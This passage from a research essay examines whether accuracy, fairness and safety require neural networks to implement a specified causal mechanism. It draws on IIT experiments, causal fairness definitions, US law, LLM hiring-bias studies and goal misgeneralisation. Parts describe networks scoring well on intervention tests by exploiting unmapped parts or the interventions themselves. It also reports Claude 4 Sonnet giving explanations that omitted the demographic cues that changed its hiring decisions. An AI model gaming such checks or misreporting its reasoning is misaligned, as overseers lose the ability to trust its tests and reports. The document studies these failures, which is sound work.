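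### Digits in unfamiliar places

The first experiment used images of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer: 0–3 selects the top-right digit, 4–6 the bottom-left and 7–9 the bottom-right. The network has to name the selected digit.

The training images never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. Each digit was missing from exactly one of the three positions, and the test used the missing combinations. The test should be easy for a network that reads digits the same way in every position.

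The researchers compared IIT with two other ways of using the specification. Multi-task training trains the network so that a simple classifier can predict each digit from the mapped activations, so it works like a probe that also changes the network. Data augmentation copies a quarter of one image into a quarter of another and uses the specification to label the result. All figures are percentages.

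| Training method | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, test images | IIA, training images | IIA, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |

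A score of 0% is worse than guessing. The network probably learned which digits appeared in each position during training, and so never output a digit it hadn't seen in that position. Making the digits easy to read from the activations didn't help, which fits the earlier evidence that a network doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can find.

IIT and augmentation both solved most of the problem, although augmentation places no requirement on the network's internals. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore seems to come from the information in the specification, in particular that a 3 means the same thing in every position. Augmentation even produced an IIA of 92% on the test images.

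The two methods are so close partly because the mapping assigns the four digits to the four quarters of an early layer, which in this type of network comes after a single convolution. Activations there are little more than a filtered copy of the image, so swapping them is much like swapping parts of the image. Mapping the digits to layers nearer the output didn't work.

The last row of the table shows that high IIA on training images does not guarantee good test accuracy. In the main version of IIT, a swap can move a digit between positions because all four variables are of the same type, so a 3 from the bottom left can go to the top right, where no training image has one. When the researchers allowed swaps only within the same position, the network never had to handle a 3 at the top right. It reached the highest IIA of all on the training images but got almost every test image wrong.

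On the unfamiliar test images, IIA rises and falls with accuracy. But measuring it there requires those images, and anyone who has them can check the network's answers directly. A developer with only the training images would have seen an IIA of 99.47% and had no warning of the failure.

### Commands and sentences

In a second experiment, a network received a command such as "walk to the small yellow cylinder" and a grid of objects, and produced a sequence of actions. The specified steps are to identify the target's size, colour and shape, find it on the grid, calculate the horizontal and vertical distances to it, and convert those distances into actions. Each test included something left out of training. The table shows the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs.

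| Training method | Yellow squares | Small cylinders | Targets to the southwest | More than ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Multi-task | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| IIT | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

Combining IIT with multi-task training did best on every test. It helped a lot with new descriptions of objects but still got most of the new routes wrong. The result for targets to the southwest is disappointing because swaps can supply some of the missing training. If the base has a target to the west and the source has one to the south, copying the source's vertical distance into the base should produce the route to a southwest target. Yet IIT alone almost never produced such a route on the test. Even the best method had an IIA of only 11.8% on this test, so the structure hadn't carried over to these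 inputs.

The third experiment used BERT and the sentence-comparison task. The researchers mapped the relation between the verb phrases to activations above the verb in the first sentence. IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the mapping was in layer 6 or later, but accuracy was lower when it was in the first few layers.

With augmentation, BERT answered perfectly but had a very low IIA. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a network needs IIT to be both accurate and interpretable. That may be too strong, because the augmented network may compute the relation somewhere other than the location they chose in advance. Before DAS existed, they had no way to learn a better mapping. Matching the causal structure did not improve accuracy over augmentation.

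### A network as the specification

Nobody has a causal model of everything a language model does, but another network can serve as one. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) also trained the student to respond as the teacher does when both undergo matching swaps of internal activations. The teacher was a 12-layer BERT, and the main student had six layers.

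| Measure | Ordinary distillation | Best result with swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 15.69 | 13.45 |
| Average score on language-understanding tasks | 75.80 | 77.14 |
| Questions with exactly the right answer | 70.23% | 71.96% |

These averages come from 15 runs, and the improvements are fairly consistent but small. Wu and colleagues report that their student, trained on 97% less data than a standard distilled model, kept 97% of that model's language-understanding score. The student trained without swaps kept about 95%, so the swaps account for little of the data saving. The experiment also shows why matching a causal model isn't automatically good for safety or fairness. A student that copies a biased teacher's mechanism will copy the bias too.

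*CAuSE* (2025) uses IIT in a similar way, to make a model that explains a classifier's decisions in words mirror the classifier's internal process.

The benefits of a human specification are clearer when a model lacks direct access to something the task requires. Language models usually receive text in chunks of several letters, without the individual characters needed for tasks such as spelling. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) assigned each character its own 16 of a layer's 512 activations, then trained the model with swaps between any two positions. If the last character of the base "abc" takes the value of the "d" in "def", reversing the string should give "dba".

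The trained models handled unfamiliar chunks better than ordinary models did. They also did best on tasks that combine spelling with meaning and context, such as choosing between "actual" and "actually" to correct "actuall". But for simply reversing strings, having a model read one character at a time worked better than imposing an internal structure.

The structure was also useful. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations for each character and used these averages to spell out chunks the model hadn't seen in training. This would be hard to do without knowing where the model stores each character.

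### Predicting blood glucose

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025), the specification was a simulator of how meals and insulin affect blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. Esponera and Cinà built a network with one module for each of the simulator's 13 variables, such as the amount of glucose in the stomach, and linked the modules much as the simulator links its variables. They trained the network on simulated patients and tested it on 30 other simulated patients.

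The simulator contains feedback loops, which don't fit this kind of network, so the main experiment used a simplified version without them. IIT reduced the average error at all four times tested, but not by much. Thirty minutes after a meal, the error was 12.0 mg/dL with IIT and 12.9 without, and after two hours it was 19.0 with IIT and 19.4 without. The differences in squared error were smaller than the typical variation between runs with ordinary training, and there was too little data for a significance test. IIT roughly halved the variation between runs at three of the four times.

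With the full simulator, IIT gave no consistent benefit across four network designs. One design had a larger error an hour after the meal with IIT (27.6 mg/dL) than without it (23.2 mg/dL). The most accurate design at 30 minutes had no connections between its modules, so it couldn't reproduce the simulator's causal structure. But its two-hour predictions were nearly the same for every patient, so it wasn't a good model overall.

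These are favourable conditions for IIT, because the simulator that served as the specification also generated the data. With real patients, the specification would be partly wrong. Esponera and Cinà note that IIT would then train those errors into the network. The method was also useful for diagnosis, because the loss for each module showed that the network was slightly worse at capturing glucose in the blood and tissues than most other variables.

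### Teaching a model to report its own activations

Some of the best recent evidence that training with interventions can help comes from language models. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report on their own internal signals, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. The main neuron tests used Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model.

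After ordinary training, the reports closely tracked the neuron's activity on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports no longer had any reliable relation to that value for neurons in late layers, unless the word came last. The model was evidently working out the likely activity from other clues in the text, which the researchers call causal bypass.

They fixed most of it by including interventions in training. In some examples, they set the neuron to a random value and trained the model to report that value. Like IIT, this trains the model to give the output that a specified causal path requires, but the new value doesn't come from another input. The model's reports also improved when no intervention was made. Their advantage over ordinary training was slight on familiar kinds of English text and greater on less familiar data, such as Bengali text.

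However, the improvement was narrow. A model trained on some neurons or layers couldn't report on others. When one model had to cover many positions in a text, its reports of natural activity were worse after training with interventions than after ordinary training. The structure held for the signals in the training set, but the model didn't learn to read its own activations in general.

### When a causal graph adds nothing

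Researchers can also impose structure by limiting which inputs affect each prediction. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studied networks that predict what happens when several simulated agents share a space, such as when two meet in a corridor too narrow to pass. An algorithm used recorded behaviour to infer a causal graph of which variables affect which, and this graph determined how strongly each input could influence a prediction.

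Across 1,240 trained models, networks with more accurate graphs made better predictions when the agents started to behave adversarially (rank correlation 0.62). But the recordings contained different amounts of random behaviour, and more randomness improved both the graphs and the predictions. Once Ghosh accounted for this, the correlation disappeared. A network without a graph predicted equally well when given the same data.

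The graph did help when agents could see only part of their surroundings and the room was larger than in training. In those conditions, one network's error was 0.53 times that of the network without a graph. But deliberately corrupting the graph increased errors in every group of environments, with median increases of 1.16 to 17.9 times.

The graph in this experiment restricts the network's inputs rather than its internal variables, so the experiment doesn't test IIT. Still, the result resembles the one for augmentation. If the things that will change later already vary in the training data, imposing the correct structure may add little. It can help more when the data can't be varied enough, but researchers then also have less evidence that the structure is correct.

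### What it costs

IIT needs a specification that gives the right output after every swap. Geiger and colleagues had one because they chose synthetic tasks that a short program can solve. A program that can label every swap can usually label new inputs too, so augmentation is easiest on the tasks where IIT can be used. For tasks such as deciding whether an essay is persuasive, nobody has a program that can label either.

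Researchers can keep a model from learning to rely on an unwanted concept without specifying an algorithm for the whole task. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, they identify the concept and remove the corresponding directions from the model's activations during training.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes a system trained without a specified causal structure. The system disables parts of itself, observes the effects and learns to predict what other interventions would do. Its predictions improved with experience. But on an image-recognition task, using them to choose which parts to repair made the network no more robust than putting the same effort into trying repairs directly.

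Choosing the mapping is a further difficulty. Geiger and colleagues found that the mapping substantially affected performance in the navigation task, but they give no general method for choosing it. A poor choice can make a network less accurate, as happened with the early layers of BERT.

Training can also fail outright. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to build 30 short programs into small transformers using a stricter form of IIT. The researchers dropped 21 because the trained networks failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one more because the program took too long to compile. That is a high failure rate for programs that people had written out in full, though ordinary training might have failed on those tasks too.

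### Training on the test

IIA is informative about an ordinary network partly because nobody trained the network to score well on it. After IIT, a high score on the same kinds of swaps mainly shows that training worked. The network may have learned the general structure or some other way to score well on those swaps.

One way is to leave part of the computation outside the mapping. Suppose a network adds three numbers by computing

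$$L + z + p - q,$$

where $L$ holds $x + y$ and both $p$ and $q$ hold $x$. Swaps at $L$ always give the right answer, because $p$ and $q$ cancel. But copying $p$ from [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] changes the output from 9 to 12. If an unfamiliar input makes $p$ and $q$ disagree, the network will add incorrectly, and no number of swaps at $L$ on familiar inputs would have revealed the problem.

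*InterpBench* found this weakness in trained networks. Some parts that the specification had no use for still had large effects on the output after IIT. The strict version of IIT therefore adds the loss

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N^{\theta}_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big),$$

where $U$ is an unmapped part and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base. Swapping an unmapped part should now change nothing. This greatly reduced the unwanted effects, but only for the kinds of input used in training. The unmapped parts could still matter on others.

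Even then, the specification leaves much of the implementation open. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses strict IIT to build the same program into transformers with two to six layers and very different widths, in order to get different implementations of it.

A network can also learn to treat interventions as a special case. Tang and colleagues looked for the parts of their models that carry a neuron's value to the report. Natural and artificial values mostly travelled through overlapping parts, which is encouraging. But some parts attended to the relevant word when the researchers had inserted an unusually large value there, and these parts mattered more for artificial values than for natural ones. The models therefore succeeded on interventions partly because they had learned to respond to the interventions themselves. The researchers tested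 natural values separately and found that the models read those too.

A developer who uses IIT should therefore keep some tests out of training, as researchers do with ordinary test data. These could include swaps on new kinds of input, swaps of several variables at once, and the removal of parts that the specification marks as essential. A test becomes less independent once the developer trains on it or uses it to choose between networks. Strict IIT already trains on swaps of unmapped parts, so those swaps are a less independent test of the networks it produces. If a regulator published the exact swaps that a network had to pass, developers could train on those too, so an auditor would need to keep some secret.

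## Does fairness require a particular mechanism?

Geiger and colleagues give fairness as one reason it might be vital for a network to match a causal model. Whether they are right depends on what fairness means. On one view, a fair system gives similar results to different groups, for instance by admitting equal shares of men and women. On another, a system is fair if protected attributes such as race and sex don't cause its decisions. The best-known formal versions of this second view constrain something other than the system's mechanism, although the view itself sounds like a requirement on the mechanism.

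### Three verdicts on one university

In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), the gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to the competitive ones. Made-up figures for two departments reproduce both rates:

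| | Easier department | Competitive department | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men admitted | 40 of 80 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 44% |
| Women admitted | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 35% |

Whether this is fair depends on the definition. Demographic parity requires the same overall rate for each group, so the university fails.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose that a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Formally,

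$$P\big(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other group $a'$. $A$ is the protected attribute, $X$ is everything else known about the person, $\hat Y$ is the decision, and $U$ stands for background factors that nobody observes. To apply the definition, one estimates $U$ from what is known about the person, sets $A$ to $a'$, and recomputes everything downstream, including $X$.

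The university fails this test too if sex influences which department people choose. A woman who applied to the competitive department might have applied to the easier one had she been a man, and her chance of admission would then have been 50% instead of 20%.

Path-specific fairness counts only some causal paths as unfair. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write it as

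$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\Pi, A, a'} \mid W] = \mathbb{E}[D \mid W].$$

$D$ is the decision, and $\Pi$ is the set of unfair paths. $D_{\Pi,A,a'}$ is the decision that results when the attribute changes to $a'$ along those paths but keeps its real value along the others. $W$ contains the characteristics that select the applicants to average over. If the only unfair path is the direct one from sex to admission, the university passes, because changing an applicant's sex without changing the department makes no difference.

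Kusner and colleagues think this verdict is reasonable if applicants choose their department freely. Someone who believes society steered these women towards the competitive subjects could call the path through department choice unfair, and admissions data can't settle that disagreement.

### A causal model of society

Both causal definitions rely on a model of how people's attributes arise in society. That model differs from the causal structure inside a classifier, and tests of the two can produce opposite results.

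Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that sets prices by predicting accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple version of their equations, $A$ is 1 for members of this group and 0 for others, $U$ is aggressiveness, the preference for red is $X = A + U$, and the accident rate equals $U$.

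Take a member of the group with $X = 4$, so that $U = 3$. Outside the group, the same driver would have had $X = 3$. The insurer could base its price on $X$ alone or on $X - A$:

| Price formula | Actual price | Price if the driver had belonged to the other group | Price if only the race input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| $X - A$ | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The first formula never uses race, but it charges this driver more for belonging to the group. The second uses race to cancel its effect on car choice, so it is counterfactually fair. An auditor who changed only the race input would accept the first formula and reject the second. The auditor must therefore specify whether the rule "ethnicity must not affect the decision" is about the network or about society before checking whether a network obeys it.

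Counterfactual fairness also places no limits on how a network calculates $X - A$. Whether the network is counterfactually fair depends only on its output for each input and on the model of society. A network could fail interchange interventions for every sensible intermediate variable and still be counterfactually fair.

The model of society is the weak point. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even when the data come from experiments. Some of the assumptions behind a counterfactual verdict therefore cannot be tested.

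### A small loss of accuracy, or a lottery

Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted first-year grades from entrance-exam scores and earlier grades, assuming that race and sex had affected both. One of their models subtracts the estimated effects of race and sex and predicts from what remains. Its typical error was 0.918, slightly higher than the 0.873 of a model that used all the information and the 0.894 of one that left out only race and sex.

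Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants, some from a group with fewer educational opportunities and therefore lower average test scores. The college saw only race and test score. To satisfy counterfactual fairness, it had to run a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of admission, whatever their score. Path-specific fairness required the same lottery when the unfair path ran from race through educational opportunities to test score.

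Under counterfactual fairness, an applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance of the applicants they might have been in the other group. This holds for the applicant with the highest chance of all, and an average can equal the highest value only if every value in it is equally high. So if this applicant might have had any score in the other group, everyone in that group must have the same highest chance. Everyone in the first group must then have it too, because their chances are averages over the other group.

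For every causal definition of fairness the researchers simulated, some other policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. They prove that a similar result holds for almost every possible population under most of these definitions. The theorem assumes that decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank them within each group, but may value diversity differently. They would all prefer the same alternative policy. Not every group of applicants is worse off, since those with low scores do better in a lottery.

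The two studies differ mainly in their assumptions about counterfactuals. If a change of race would shift every applicant's score by the same amount, the argument for the lottery fails, and the college can use a different cut-off for each group. The subtraction in the law-school study relies on this kind of assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare in practice. Counterfactual fairness therefore either reduces accuracy slightly or requires a lottery, depending on an assumption that admissions data can't confirm.

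Requiring equal outcomes doesn't necessarily involve smaller trade-offs than requiring a particular mechanism. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove an analogous result for equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups and doesn't mention causes.

### Can anyone change race and nothing else?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the causal definitions at a more basic level. In a causal model, it must be possible to change one variable's mechanism without disturbing the others. For Berkeley, this means changing applicants' sex without changing what influences their choice of department. They argue that this is a mistake about sex as a social category, because many of its supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. On their view, changing sex while keeping all of these fixed would remove the social meaning that makes sex discrimination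 wrong.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) answers this question with causal abstraction, a theory that researchers also use to study networks. Two of the paper's co-authors, Thomas Icard and Frederick Eberhardt, helped develop the theory. In the paper's example, a bird pecks at anything red. An object can't change from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan, so "red" and "crimson" can't be separate causes in one model. But they can appear in two models, one detailed and one simple, with a mapping between them.

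On this account, race is a variable in the simple model. The mapping pairs it with a group of attributes in a more detailed model, which might include appearance, ancestry, name and education. Changing someone's race means changing enough of these attributes that the mapping assigns a different race. The objection no longer applies, because race and its components are in different models.

Under the theory, a test of discrimination must also meet a condition to work. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. For this result to measure the effect of race, the mapping must satisfy the usual condition for causal abstraction, that different ways of changing race have the same effect. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" may not have the same effect as replacing Harvard with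 Howard, a historically Black university. If the effects differ a lot, there is no single "effect of race".

This answers the logical objection well, but it leaves a moral question open. In 2020, the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose employer had fired him for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed the employee's sex, but they disagreed about what else should change. Mossé and colleagues accept that such choices are partly moral. They also don't claim to have shown that a suitable mapping exists for race, which they regard as largely an empirical question.

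People often confuse two causal questions about fairness. One is whether a person would have been treated better if their race had been different. The other is whether they would have been treated better if society had attached different norms to race. Even a complete description of a network couldn't answer the second question, because it is about how society might have been.

### Treatment and impact in US law

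US employment law uses both ideas of fairness. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. If a worker shows that a specific practice has this effect, the employer must show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

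An impact claim begins with a hiring model's outcomes, but the employer's defence is partly about what produces them. The employer would want evidence about which applicant features affect the score and whether those features matter for the job.

Claims about treatment come closer to requiring a particular mechanism. In the 2020 case, the Supreme Court described a test that changes one thing at a time and checks whether the outcome changes. An auditor can run that test with outputs alone. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that Title VII also forbids making sex "a motivating factor", even when other factors motivated the decision too. Suppose a network lowers an applicant's score for her sex and again for lack of experience, and either penalty is enough for rejection. Changing only her sex leaves the decision the same, so an auditor who sees only decisions would miss its influence, though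 the score might reveal it.

The law can also conflict with the causal definitions. According to *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, US constitutional law usually forbids using sex as a proxy for other traits. A strict ban on using a protected attribute would exclude formulas like $X - A$, even where only such formulas meet Kusner and colleagues' definition of fairness.

During 2026, federal agencies moved away from treating disparate impact as discrimination. In June, the Justice Department concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) conflict with Title VII. In July, the Education Department stopped treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). On October 16, the EEOC submitted for review a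 rule that would withdraw most of its disparate-impact guidance, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The agency's agenda listed January 2027 as the rule's effective date.

None of this changes Title VII itself. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring impact claims, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out. Outcome data matter for both impact and intent claims, because a large disparity that an employer can't explain can also be circumstantial evidence of intent. The shift towards intent may therefore increase the importance of evidence about mechanisms less than it seems to.

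### What a regulator could test

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, work out what a regulator would need to certify a bank's lending system. The bank must disclose the system's inputs and how it obtains them, and let the regulator run the system on any input. The bank can keep everything else secret.

The regulator first decides which variables are sensitive, such as gender, and which are allowed, such as salary, even though it is correlated with gender. The system is fair if changing the sensitive variables while keeping the allowed ones fixed never changes a decision. This definition is stricter than the earlier ones, which compare probabilities or averages, because it must hold for every applicant.

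The bank could cheat by hiding gender in the inputs. For example, it could convert salaries into its own units and then change the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 would become 87,320 for a man or 87,321 for a woman. The system could then base its decisions entirely on gender while appearing to use only salary. The regulator therefore has to know how the bank calculates each input.

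Proxies are harder to deal with. Suppose the system learns from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but the bank's system treats the holidays as a separate input, so changing the applicant's recorded religion doesn't change them. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a statistical check on whether the disallowed inputs reveal anything about sensitive variables beyond what the allowed ones reveal. The check has to consider inputs in combination. For example, pet ownership might be equally common among men and women but be correlated with a high salary only among men. Pet ownership and salary together would then reveal more about gender than salary alone. A bank with better machine learning than the regulator might still find proxies that the regulator misses.

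Certifying a system for every possible applicant is co-NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. With 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, there are $2^{1000}$ possible applicants. But checking one applicant is quick if there are only a few sensitive variables, and Chockler and Halpern suggest testing a large sample of real applicants.

One of their examples shows that a system can approve everyone and still be unfair under this definition. In a simple model, all women have low salaries and low impulsivity, and all men have high salaries and high impulsivity. The bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everyone. If salary is an allowed variable, the system is still unfair, because changing a woman's gender while keeping her salary low would make her impulsivity high, and the bank would reject her.

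This resembles the AND network, which failed only on states that none of its inputs could produce. In the model, no man has a low salary, so the unfair rule harms nobody. The rule would matter if a man with a low salary applied.

The regulator can run most of these checks without access to the system's internals, provided salary is an input. But a language model that reads a whole application may infer the applicant's salary. The regulator would then have to edit the application or intervene inside the model to keep salary fixed.

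### Hiring models that pass simple tests

Language models already screen job applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether telling models not to discriminate is enough to make them fair. They asked models whether to interview each candidate, using IT-sector résumés that differed only in names signalling race and gender. A fair model should therefore have satisfied both ideas of fairness, with equal interview rates and no effect of race or gender.

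In simple prompts, four anti-bias instructions all worked well. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates rose from about 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model. With details about Meta, the gap was 6–9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. It remained when the researchers removed all language about diversity from Meta's description.

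Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned this.

The researchers then edited the activations of four open-weight models. They took a separate set of made-up scenarios and calculated the average activations for each racial group and each gender. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $u$, which they rescaled to length 1. They then replaced every activation $v$ with

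$$v' = v - (u \cdot v - b)\,u,$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. For example, if one group averages 3 and the other averages 1, the edit sets every activation to 2 along $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged. They did this for race and gender in every layer and at every word.

The remaining bias was usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even in the realistic prompts. On a standard knowledge test, three of the models lost about 1 percentage point or less, and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7.

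The edit also provided evidence about the mechanism. When résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group, the models preferred those that mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to those that mentioned Georgetown or Emory. The edit removed most of this preference, even though the researchers had found the direction it used without using any colleges. That suggests the models were inferring race rather than responding to the colleges' prestige or location, although the direction might also carry other information correlated with race.

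The researchers discovered the bias by testing outputs. The internal edit then corrected it in situations where instructions had failed. This supports the idea that controlling a mechanism can generalise better than controlling behaviour in a few tested situations. However, the prompts still lacked full job descriptions, the study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Internal edits also don't always work this well. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier study that used DAS to remove race from two smaller models. That edit cut bias by about half and generalised poorly to new prompts.

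### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's internal information about demographics predicts its fairness in a new place. They trained 3,456 networks to read chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The networks differed in diagnosis, demographic attribute studied, training method, settings and random seed.

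Some networks were trained to detect a particular disease, and others to detect scans with no sign of disease. The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between groups in how often a network missed a disease or labeled a sick patient healthy. To measure how much demographic information a network contained, they trained a probe to predict age, race or sex from its internal features. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

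Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to be less fair. The correlation was 0.82 for age when predicting a healthy scan, 0.71 for race when detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex when detecting a collapsed lung. Several training methods could shrink the fairness gaps in the Boston data without losing much accuracy. But fairer networks were often worse calibrated across groups, meaning that the reliability of their predicted risks varied more from group to group.

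The researchers then ran the networks on five other collections of X-rays, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Accuracy in Boston predicted accuracy elsewhere well, but fairness in Boston didn't predict fairness elsewhere well. In 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In a separate test, a network trained in California was equally likely to declare sick men and sick women healthy there, but in Boston it made this mistake 3.2 percentage points more often for women.

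A hospital choosing a network using only the Boston data could pick the one with the smallest fairness gap or the one containing the least demographic information. Across 42 combinations of new data, diagnosis and attribute, the networks with the least demographic information were fairer on average. The training method that removes this information also did best of the six tested.

This is some of the best evidence that looking inside a network can help predict fairness in untested situations, but it is indirect. The researchers didn't intervene on the demographic information in trained networks, and whatever reduces that information during training may also have other effects. *Drop the shortcuts*, a related study of medical images, similarly reports that altering the training images both improved fairness and made race harder to detect.

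More recent models can have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that, across five datasets, a general-purpose X-ray model missed disease more often in groups such as Black and female patients, and had larger fairness gaps than radiologists did. The model's features also contained a lot of information about race.

Removing demographic information isn't always right. Yang and colleagues note that sex is a cause of differences in breast-cancer risk, so a good model should take it into account. Unlike surgical ink in skin images, a demographic attribute can be a shortcut for one disease and a legitimate clue for another.

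### Which fairness claims need the mechanism?

Most of the claims in this debate are about outputs, sometimes combined with a model of society:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Is access to the internals necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Groups have equal acceptance or error rates | Outputs for each group and, for error rates, the correct answers | No |
| Changing an attribute in the input doesn't change the decision | Outputs on pairs of inputs | No, but it can help to cover untested inputs |
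| The decision is counterfactually or path-specifically fair | Outputs on real and counterfactual inputs, and a causal model of society | No |
| The system will stay fair in a new setting | Tests there, if possible | No, but it can help before such tests are possible |
| The system doesn't infer ethnicity and use it | Interventions on the relevant internal variables | Usually |

The last claim is the most likely to need a particular mechanism. Bellot and colleagues proved that an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal its view of fairness, which suggests a similar limit on what we can learn from outputs. But it's less clear how much an internal difference should matter when outputs are identical.

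Suppose one network combines an applicant's name, postcode and college into a single internal variable that tracks ethnicity, then lowers the score accordingly. A second network subtracts a separate amount for each of the three, and the total always equals the first network's deduction. An intervention can distinguish the networks, because only the first has a single variable to remove. But both penalise the same people by the same amount, so an applicant has no reason to prefer the second.

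In this case, the unfairness seems to lie in the scores. The internal variable is useful because it helps explain the penalty and gives engineers a place to remove it. Someone who thinks discrimination depends on the reasons for a decision may still object more strongly to the first network, and a legal rule about motivating factors could support that view.

Even then, the rule forbids only one kind of influence. None of these claims requires a network to follow a complete algorithm that someone specified in advance.

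## Does safety require a particular mechanism?

If a safety requirement covers only a system's behaviour, the mechanism matters mainly when the system's good behaviour in tests depends on something that will be missing when it is used.

### A coin that moved

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, apparently because they had learned to move right.

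This is goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The formal definition refers only to behaviour. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if its reward in the new setting is low and, on average,

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is what the agent does over a whole episode. The left side is how likely $\tau$ is for an agent pursuing some reward, and the right side is how likely it is for a policy that isn't optimising anything.

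A success rate alone can hide the fact that an agent isn't pursuing the intended goal. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any tendency to look for the coin.

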